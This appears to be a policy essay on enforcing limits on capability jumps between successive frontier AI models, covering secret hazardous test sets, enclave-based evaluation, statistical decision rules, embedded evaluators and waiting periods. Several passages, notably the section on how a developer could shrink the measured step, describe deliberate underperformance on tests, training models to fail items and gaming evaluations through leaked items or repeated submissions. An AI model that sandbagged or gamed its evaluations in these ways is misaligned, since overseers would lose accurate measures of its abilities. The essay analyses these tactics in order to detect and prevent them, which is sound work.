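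Containment adds staff and equipment to every round of tests. Testers must check that the environment is sealed before each run, watch the model while it works and be able to stop it. They also need records detailed enough to identify every run that a fault affected. Reviewing Anthropic's 141,006 sessions by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken 11,750 hours. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. At the $6,000 a week each assumed above, they would cost $900,000 a week, though their work covers more than testing.

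A sealed environment also needs substitutes for what a model would normally find online. Epoch AI's Erdős test has no network access, so Epoch supplied the source files of 476,000 mathematics papers (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A realistic cyber test would need working copies of the services an attacker would use, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

Poor copies could lower a model's score, so testers would have to rerun the baseline in the new environment. This would cost $510,000 per domain for 1,700 of the expensive items.

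## Keeping hazardous test sets secret

Testers who seal an environment to contain a model also have to keep the test items secret, for three reasons. The most obvious is that an item might help an attacker. One question about why a virus culture failed may be fairly harmless, but several hundred with correct answers would amount to a troubleshooting manual. Biology items may stay dangerous indefinitely, whereas a cyber item becomes much less dangerous once people have patched the flaw it uses.

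Test items can also get into training data by accident and inflate scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. Testers no longer need to keep an item secret for this reason once they retire it.

The last reason is that a developer who knows the items could get around a step limit by deliberately training the candidate to fail them. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) shows how easily a score can fall on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of hazardous knowledge. Adding an instruction to the prompt reduced accuracy on all of its hazardous subjects. Testers who control the prompt can remove such an instruction, but they would find it harder to detect the same behaviour if a developer had trained it into the weights.

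### Why a step limit wears out its tests

Testers can enforce a level threshold by giving each model new items of similar difficulty, but to measure a step precisely they have to give the baseline and the candidate the same items and reuse them at every checkpoint. A regulator that reviews six candidates a year and tests each at four checkpoints runs the test 24 times. If each run has a 2% chance of leaking the items, the chance of at least one leak in the year is 38%. At 0.2% per run, it is about 5%.

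A regulator could write an entirely new test for each clearance and give it to both models. At the $500 per item assumed earlier, covering eight domains would cost $6.8 million per clearance. Testers would still reuse the items at every checkpoint of the same training run.

As noted earlier, a leak makes the step look too large if only the candidate trained on the items, and too small if only the baseline did. To see by how much, let p be a model's true score, from 0 to 1, and c the share of items that it has memorised. If it always solves those, its measured score is:

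measured score = p + c × (1 − p)

In the table, the baseline's true score is 40% and 10% of the items have leaked. The limit is 5 points.

| Who trained on the leaked items | Measured step if the true step is 2 points | Measured step if the true step is 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Only the candidate | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Only the baseline | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Both models | 1.8 | 7.2 |

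A developer could appear careful and still produce the results in the third row by removing leaked test items from the candidate's training data and saying nothing about the baseline's training data.

If both models trained on the test items, most of the error cancels. This assumes they memorised equal shares of them, which may be wrong. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that the same contamination inflates scores more in larger models, so a candidate much larger than its baseline could still show a false jump.

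### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

A developer can learn to beat a test without seeing any of its items, as long as it gets a score for each attempt. It submits a version of the model, changes something, submits again and keeps the changes that moved the score in the direction it wanted. Some of those changes alter the model's real ability, but others only affect its score on this particular set of items. The more often a developer repeats this process, which statisticians call adaptive reuse, the less accurately the score predicts how the model would do on new items.

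Choosing among many versions is the simplest form. Trask and colleagues describe a frontier company that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best one. Under a step limit, the developer would submit the lowest scorer instead. In the earlier test of 1,700 items, a model with a true step of exactly 5 points has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tried 27 such variants and their errors were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one passed. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

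Testing checkpoints makes this harder to prevent, because a developer needs to know how close it is to the limit. The regulator could report only whether a checkpoint is safely within the limit, near it or over it. It could also count every submission and allow one official attempt at clearance, with a second attempt only on new test items.

### Rotating items around a protected set

Regular replacement slows both kinds of wear. Suppose a domain has 1,700 items, of which 300 are protected anchor items and 1,400 are ordinary. Testers replace a quarter of the ordinary items at each clearance, so no ordinary item is used in more than four clearances. They run both models on the current set, including the new items. Each round of replacements costs $175,000 per domain, or $1.4 million for eight domains, which is about a fifth of the cost of building entirely new sets.

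The anchor items stay the same in every version of the test, which lets testers link the versions. Reusing them would make them the most exposed items, so testers should use them only in the final test before clearance and never give the developer a separate score for them. It would be sensible to keep a second anchor set unused in case the first leaks.

Testers can also compare the candidate's gains on ordinary and anchor items. If it gained 8 points on ordinary items and 2 on anchor items, the ordinary ones may have leaked. But the comparison is not very sensitive. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the items, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A leak of 10% of the ordinary items to the candidate alone, as in the table, would produce a statistically significant difference only slightly more than half the time. A larger anchor set would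 catch more leaks but be harder to protect.

SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risk, already does something similar. It keeps holdout sets that it never shares externally and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on its other items. It also adds canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make a leaked file easy to find in a search.

### Who holds the existing tests

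Three existing tests show how differently evaluators have handled the same problem.

| Test | Who holds the items | Who runs them | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio, and some developers | SecureBio, and some developers | Scores, error margins and comparisons with experts |
| WMDP | Anyone | Anyone | The questions that passed a safety review |
| US nuclear weapons tests | The US government | Government staff in a secure environment | That the tests took place, and results for a safeguard based on them |

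SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that VCT began with more than 500 questions from 68 experts, and that 322 questions survived review. SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous, so a leak of the whole test would not reveal that material. When it runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and scoring information, and it reports only overall results so that nobody can train for particular tasks. Its terms forbid developers from training on any part of its tests.

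Developers have run some of SecureBio's items themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one developer's results on VCT's text-only questions and on 100 questions about dangerous human pathogens. It describes VCT as having 279 questions, of which 107 need no image, whereas SecureBio's original had 322, of which 101 needed no image. A regulator therefore could not measure a capability jump by subtracting a score on one version from a score on the other. SecureBio is also to integrate VCT into the European Commission's assessments of AI models, and each new user adds another place from which the items could leak.

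WMDP's designers take the opposite approach and publish everything they can. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 WMDP questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the designers immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped to assess whether publication would comply with US export controls. On request, CAIS and SecureBio share a related collection of biology papers, used to test methods for removing knowledge from models, with people who agree not to pass it on.

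This filtering protects against attackers but not against contamination or deliberate training, because every developer can read the questions. It also removes the questions closest to real harm. WMDP is useful for research, but a step measured on it would mean little if the developer had a reason to lower the score.

Governments can test with material that no company may see. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. After a year of this testing, Anthropic says, NNSA gave it a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough to share. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that recognises conversations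 about nuclear weapons. To test the filter, Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked that they were labelled correctly. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The public therefore knows how well the filter did on artificial prompts but not how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons. For a step limit, NNSA could in principle announce only that a candidate had gained less than the permitted amount, but outsiders couldn't check this.

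### When both sides have something to hide

An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's usual interface sends it every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator cannot verify the promise. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but these are among its most valuable secrets and may be dangerous if stolen. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

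Both sides could give their secrets, the model and the test, to a third party. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this option and notes that privacy then depends entirely on the third party. Three technical methods are intended to reduce the amount of trust needed.

**Hashed answers.** A hash function turns any text into a string of characters from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. The evaluator publishes the questions with the hash of each correct answer. Anyone can then mark a response by hashing it and checking whether it matches the published hash. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes this method for dangerous subjects, so that people can measure a model's knowledge without receiving an answer key. It calls the method an imperfect balance between verifying knowledge and preventing people from acquiring it.

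Hashing the answers suits questions with one exact answer that is hard to guess. It would not hide the answers to a test like VCT, where each question has four to ten statements and the model must select the correct ones. A computer could hash all of the possible selections for a question, at most 1,024, almost instantly. Hashing also leaves the questions public, so developers can still train models to answer them correctly or to fail them.

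**Secure enclaves.** An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove what software it is running. In the method of Trask and colleagues, a test goes as follows:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the items and the marking code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
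3. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software. Each side checks that this matches the public code it expects, and sends nothing if it does not.
4. Each side uploads its secrets in encrypted form. Code runs only when both have approved it, and any hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the combined results to the evaluator. It then shuts down.

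*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the enclave signs a record of the exact weights, test items and marking code behind each result. A regulator enforcing a step limit could use two such records to prove that the baseline was the model it had cleared and that the candidate was tested on the same items, without revealing any of them.

The technology has moved from toy examples to real secrets in two years. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The trial used GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

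*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential prompts. The prompts came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmark consortium MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The test hid the prompts and responses from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

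Flash Lite is a small model, and the test used ordinary prompts on one chip. The strongest models run on many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information about such a system. According to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of messages between chips could also reveal secrets about the model. A cyber test in which an agent works for days with many tools would be harder still. If testers received only combined results, they could not read the transcripts to check for cheating or poor elicitation.

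Running costs are no longer the main obstacle to testing models in enclaves. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran on general-purpose processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. It also needed a compressed model, which partly explains why accuracy on MMLU was 51.4% instead of 58.9%. If only the candidate model were tested in an enclave, a 7.5-point drop like this could hide a violation. Newer AI chips have enclaves built in, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

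Enclave users still have to trust the chip maker, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that they also have to trust the cloud company to protect the hardware from physical attack. In the Gemini test, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. A regulator should require a cloud service that the developer does not control, or run the machines itself.

**Cryptographic proofs.** *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with hidden weights had achieved a stated score. The developer runs the model and produces the score with a proof that anyone can check. The method needs no special hardware,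 but it protects only the weights, not the questions, because the inputs are public and the developer must have them to run the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe related proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which would rule out long tests of large models for now. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove its score on a public test or on items the regulator has retired.

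### Contesting a secret test

If a regulator blocks a model because of its answers to questions the developer isn't allowed to read, the developer can't argue that a question was ambiguous or that the answer key was wrong. The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath showed that such errors are common. SecureBio also found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers to VCT questions, and concluded that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard.

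A few faulty test items can change whether a candidate passes. On the 1,700-item test, the highest measured step that passes is 3 points. If the candidate solves 60 more items than the baseline, its step is 3.5 points and it fails. If ten items that only the candidate solved turn out to be faulty, removing them lowers the step to just under 3 points, and the candidate passes.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a test measures what its name suggests. Anterola and colleagues list independent replication among the requirements for a good indicator of risk. They rejected OpenAI's internal version of CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws, partly because it lacked independent replication. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on that version, while the best result in the original study of the full public set was about 20%. Newer models could explain some of this gap, but outsiders can't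 tell how much. The problem also affects other governments. CEPA, an American think tank, observes that they do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified assessments by the US government.

Cleared reviewers are the best remedy for the developer's complaint. In some British national-security cases, a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for a party who may not see it. A developer could likewise choose a scientist from an approved list to read the disputed items. Only items on which the two models disagree affect the measured step. If those are a quarter of 1,700 items, the reviewer has 425 to read, which takes just over 100 hours at 15 minutes each. The reviewer should also read a sample of the others, since a faulty answer key can mark both models wrong and hide a real gain. Reviewers would have to be barred from working for the developer for some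 years afterwards, and the public would still have to rely on a few people's judgment.

Publishing harmless sample items would let outsiders judge whether the questions are clear and the marking is fair, but it would not show that the secret items are correct or measure the same ability. SecureBio wrote two further tests modelled on VCT, and in its assessment of GPT-5.5, a checkpoint scored 56.2% on the one about general laboratory methods and 64.7% on the one about especially dangerous pathogens. Tests of the same form can therefore give quite different scores, and a gain on the harmless test may not match the gain on the other. Testers could also run both models on the sample items and publish how closely the gain matches the one on the secret items.

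Evaluators could publish more informative statistics than they usually do. SecureBio reported the checkpoint's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but that margin appears to cover only the variation between repeated runs. The standard error is about 2.8 points when it also accounts for the choice of questions. A regulator could release a table showing which items each model solved, with one row per item, in random order and without the items' text. Outsiders could then calculate the step and its error. Developers should receive this table only after the items are retired, because it might help them work out which answers to change.

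A regulator can also publish a hash of every test item before it tests the candidate. It should add a secret random string to each item before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash. If the regulator later releases the retired items that are safe to publish, anyone can check that it did not alter them to suit the verdict. An unaltered test can still be flawed, and a second institute with its own secret items would provide better evidence of validity. If two independently written tests both show a jump, a mistake in either set of questions is an unlikely explanation.

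These remedies work better in cyber than in biology. Cyber items can be published once the software flaws they use have been patched, so outsiders can check old rulings after a delay of months. Many biology items can never be published, so a developer would have to trust cleared reviewers. In return, the regulator should review the developer's case quickly and provide a new set of items whenever the reviewers find enough faults in the items to change the result.

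## From noisy measurements to a ruling

Once the tests are over and any faulty items are out, a regulator has a measured step and a standard error for each domain. It then needs a rule for turning those numbers into a decision. Under a proof-of-violation rule, a candidate passes unless testers can show that its true step exceeds the limit. Under a proof-of-compliance rule, it passes only if testers can show that its true step is within the limit. With a 5% error rate, the two rules are:

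proof of violation: block if measured step − 1.645 × standard error > limit

proof of compliance: clear if measured step + 1.645 × standard error < limit

Under both proof of violation and proof of compliance, the guard band is 1.645 standard errors. With a limit of 5 points and the earlier test of 1,700 shared items, that is 2 points. Proof of violation adds the guard band to the limit, so the highest measured step that passes is 7 points, and a model somewhat over the limit can still pass. Proof of compliance subtracts it, which lowers the highest passing step to 3 points and means that a model somewhat under the limit can still fail.

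| True step | Chance of passing under proof of violation | Chance of passing under proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Almost 100% | 80% |
| 4 points | 99% | 21% |
| 5 points | 95% | 5% |
| 6 points | 79% | 1% |
| 8 points | 20% | Almost 0% |

If the test has a quarter as many items, the guard band doubles to 4 points and the cut-offs move to 9 and 1. Developers would therefore prefer small tests when the rule requires proof of violation and large tests when it requires proof of compliance.

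The case for requiring proof of violation is that blocking a model is a serious use of state power, which the state should have to justify. British police usually allow drivers a margin above the speed limit for much the same reason. Requiring proof of compliance also lets a regulator block almost any model by running too few test items, whether out of hostility or for lack of money.

The case for requiring developers to prove compliance is that they have the model, the money and the choice of when to apply. A developer can resubmit a wrongly blocked model after a larger test, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Medicine regulators likewise expect manufacturers to show that a drug is safe. This seems the better rule for dangerous domains, provided that the developer has the right to pay for more test items and the regulator must use them.

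The guard band should also cover systematic errors, which adding test items doesn't reduce. If differences in elicitation could plausibly shift the result by 1 point, the cut-off under proof of compliance falls from 3 points to 2. A candidate whose true step is 2 points then passes only half the time.

### A real measurement near a limit

Anthropic's attempt to measure how much AI speeds up its research shows how much the choice of rule can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said publicly in August that the speed-up was still less than twofold. In a private version of its report, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"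 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving from all causes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a rate 1.9 times that before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law had capped the rate at 2 times the earlier one, Anthropic would have passed under proof of violation, because the lower bound is below 2, and failed under proof of compliance, because the upper bound is above 2.

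According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the error in each model's score, and other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster. A regulator that chose its analysis after seeing the data could reach either verdict.

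The burden of proof also affects how much effort a developer puts into its evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. Under proof of violation, a developer would face no consequence for relying on such a survey, but under proof of compliance it would have to produce better evidence before it could proceed.

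### Eight domains at once

Suppose a candidate must pass in eight domains under proof of compliance. If it breaks the limit in biology, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the biology test, and good results in other domains can't make up for failing it. Adding domains therefore doesn't raise the chance of wrongly clearing a violator.

It does raise the chance of wrongly blocking a compliant model. If the candidate's true step is 2 points everywhere and it has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all eight is:

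0.8⁸ = 0.17, or 17%

This assumes that errors in different domains are independent. If they tend to go in the same direction, the figure is between 17% and 80%. A specialised candidate is also more likely to pass. One that gained 2 points in three domains and nothing in the other five would pass about half the time.

For the candidate to pass all eight tests 80% of the time, it needs a 97.2% chance of passing each one, since 0.972⁸ is about 0.8. The 3 points between its true step and the limit must then cover about 3.56 standard errors (1.645 + 1.92) instead of 2.49. That takes about 3,500 items per domain, roughly twice as many as before. At $500 an item, the additional 14,400 items across eight domains would cost about $7.2 million.

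Retesting only the domains that a candidate fails would use items more efficiently. But a second attempt gives violators another chance to pass, so each attempt needs a stricter cut-off, 2.6 points instead of 3, to keep the total error at or below 5%. With 1,700 new items for each retest, the same candidate would pass all eight domains 46% of the time and use about 2,200 items per domain on average. With a single test of 2,200 items per domain, it would pass only 36% of the time.

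When a ruling against a candidate requires proof of violation, testing more domains produces more false alarms for candidates close to the limit. A candidate exactly at the limit in all eight domains has a 34% chance of failing at least one test. Reducing that chance to 5% requires raising the cut-off from 7 points to 8. A candidate with a true step of 7 points in one domain would then pass that domain's test about 80% of the time, instead of 50%.

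### How small steps add up

Ten successive models that each gain 2 points over the previous one all satisfy a 5-point limit, yet the last is 20 points above the original. If the regulator measured every model against the original instead, the third would fail because it is 6 points higher.

A fixed reference catches slow accumulation, but it turns the step limit into a ceiling. No model above that ceiling could pass until the regulator chose a new reference, however much people had learned from the models in between. The previous model is the better starting point for judging whether a new model's failures will be familiar, because it is the one people have been using.

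Adding up the recorded steps is a poor substitute for measuring from a fixed reference. If testers use new items for each comparison, the errors of ten steps combine into a margin of about ±7.5 points on the total. A direct comparison of the first and last models on 1,700 items would have a margin of about ±3 points, even if the models disagreed on 40% of the items. Small biases matter more, because an error that understates the gain by half a point at every clearance understates the total by 5 points after ten. Direct comparison requires a working copy of the old model and a test that suits both models, which becomes harder to find as the gap between them grows.

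A regulator could therefore use both starting points. It might allow 5 points above the previous model and 10 above a reference that it moves once a year, after reviewing how the cleared models have failed. In the example, the fifth model would reach the cumulative cap and the sixth would have to wait. Measurement error applies to the cap too, so a regulator that wanted proof of compliance would stop the series a model or two earlier.

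A minimum wait between clearances also limits accumulation. With a limit of 5 points, a 14-day wait allows up to 130 points a year, a 60-day wait allows 30 and a 90-day wait allows 20. The best score on Epoch's general index has been rising by 14 points a year, so even the 90-day wait would not slow that trend, but it would prevent a much faster one and guarantee some time to study each model. A cumulative cap limits the total gain but allows a developer to make all of it in a week, so the two remedies work best together.

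### How a developer could shrink the measured step

A developer can make a step look smaller by raising the baseline's score or lowering the candidate's. Adding 2 points to the baseline's score and taking 2 from the candidate's makes a true step of 7 points look like 3. Under proof of compliance, with 1,700 items, this would raise the candidate's chance of passing the test from less than 0.1% to about 50%.

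| What the developer could do | Checks |
|---|---|
| Put more effort into eliciting the baseline, or train it on tasks like those in the test | An independent team retests both models with equal effort and compares ordinary items with protected ones |
| Train the candidate to underperform | Testers fine-tune it on similar tasks, look for domains that lag behind its general gains, and inspect the training data |
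| Assign a gain to a domain with a loose limit, or have a domain removed | The regulator defines domains by their tests, and removing one requires published reasons and a delay |
| Submit a checkpoint just before the training that will improve it most | Clearance covers only the weights and scaffold that testers examined, and further training needs a new test |
| Submit many similar variants until one passes by luck | Testers count submissions and allow one official attempt on each set of items |

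A developer could also seek clearance for a model it never intends to use. Suppose the last model in use scores 40, and the developer gets clearance for one at 45 that it never uses, then for one at 50 that it does. Each step is within the limit, but customers and defenders face a jump from 40 to 50. To prevent this, the rules could make a cleared model the baseline only after a period of real use.

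Testing only at release leaves an even larger gap. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished between July and October. A regulator that tested only at release would have missed the steps between them. Unreleased models can also change a measured trend. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised its estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Developers would therefore have to obtain clearance before using a model internally and register every large training run when it begins.

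### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these checks require someone with access to the company's records. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing access much like an employee's. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

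Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

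METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the company arranged separately from the embedded programme, says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Such redactions might be tolerable in a published opinion, but for a ruling, a regulator or its cleared reviewers would need to see the evidence in full.

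The evaluators' independence is another concern, because companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company. A regulator could go further by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from an industry levy.

The number of evaluators limits what they can measure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The earlier cost estimate for a step limit assumed 40 people working on elicitation alone for a week at each checkpoint. Six evaluators could not do that work, but they could check it by confirming that testers received the right checkpoint, counting submissions,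 comparing the effort spent on each model and searching the training data for leaked items. To measure a step themselves, they would need to run both models. METR's acceleration study relied on records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

### Waiting periods

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

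Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen the period and has separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

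Embedded evaluators could inspect access records to check whether a company had kept to the wait. Deciding when a wait is due is harder, because someone has to measure whether a model's capabilities are "significantly greater". If that meant 5 points above the previous model, ten steps of 2 points would never trigger a wait. Measuring from the last model that had completed a wait would prevent this, since the third step would bring the total to 6 points and trigger one.

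Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and his model generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Häggström objects that even six generations of 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Both Lifland and Häggström want a much longer slowdown. A 14-day wait is also too short for most of the testing a step limit needs, though it would allow a week of automated tests and some time to examine the results.

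### The power to block a model

Amodei's proposed law would let the government block commercial releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A step limit with a published scale, error rate and cut-off would leave less to judgment in each case, although officials would still have to choose all three.

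The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission's AI Office to demand documents, test general-purpose models through an interface or with access to source code, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could use this access to run the same tests on two models and measure the step between them, but the Act sets no limit on that step. The Act's rules also apply mainly to models on the EU market, so the office might not see a model that a company used only internally.

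Regulators need measurements as well as legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the main requirements of a proposed US federal framework depend on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that outside evaluators could verify. thezvi doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. All three objections apply more to a step limit on loss of control than to one on cyber offence, where tests have definite outcomes.

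### Objections about state power and competition

Some critics worry more about the regulator than about the models. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says the regulator is the plan's single point of failure because Amodei doesn't explain how to keep its officials in check. Fixed cut-offs, deadlines for rulings and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but not remove it, since officials who choose the tests can still make a limit stricter without changing the law.

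Le Pogam also argues that rules suited to laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the terms and shut others out. The same post reports that Mark Zuckerberg told laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei accepts that coordination raises competition problems and suggests limited antitrust exemptions for safety work. An exemption for sharing test methods would be easier to defend than one for agreeing on release dates. Testing costs would also fall hardest on small developers, though public funding could prevent much of that.

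Deciding whose model should serve as the baseline is harder. Suppose the leading company has cleared a model at 60 points, and a rival whose last cleared model scored 45 trains one that scores 58. The new model exceeds the limit if the baseline is the rival's own last cleared model, because the jump is 13 points, so the rule protects the leader. It passes if the baseline is the best model any company has cleared, but the rival's staff have never operated anything so capable, and a model trained differently from the leader's may fail in different ways.

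The baseline for measuring a jump could vary by domain. In cyber offence, an industry-wide baseline is reasonable if the 60-point model has been in wide use, because defenders have already had to prepare for attackers who have it. For abilities that would make a misaligned model dangerous, such as working unnoticed, the rival company's own experience matters more, so its jump should be measured from its own last model.

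Neither baseline answers the objection that an American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day delay could therefore use up a quarter to a half of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too.
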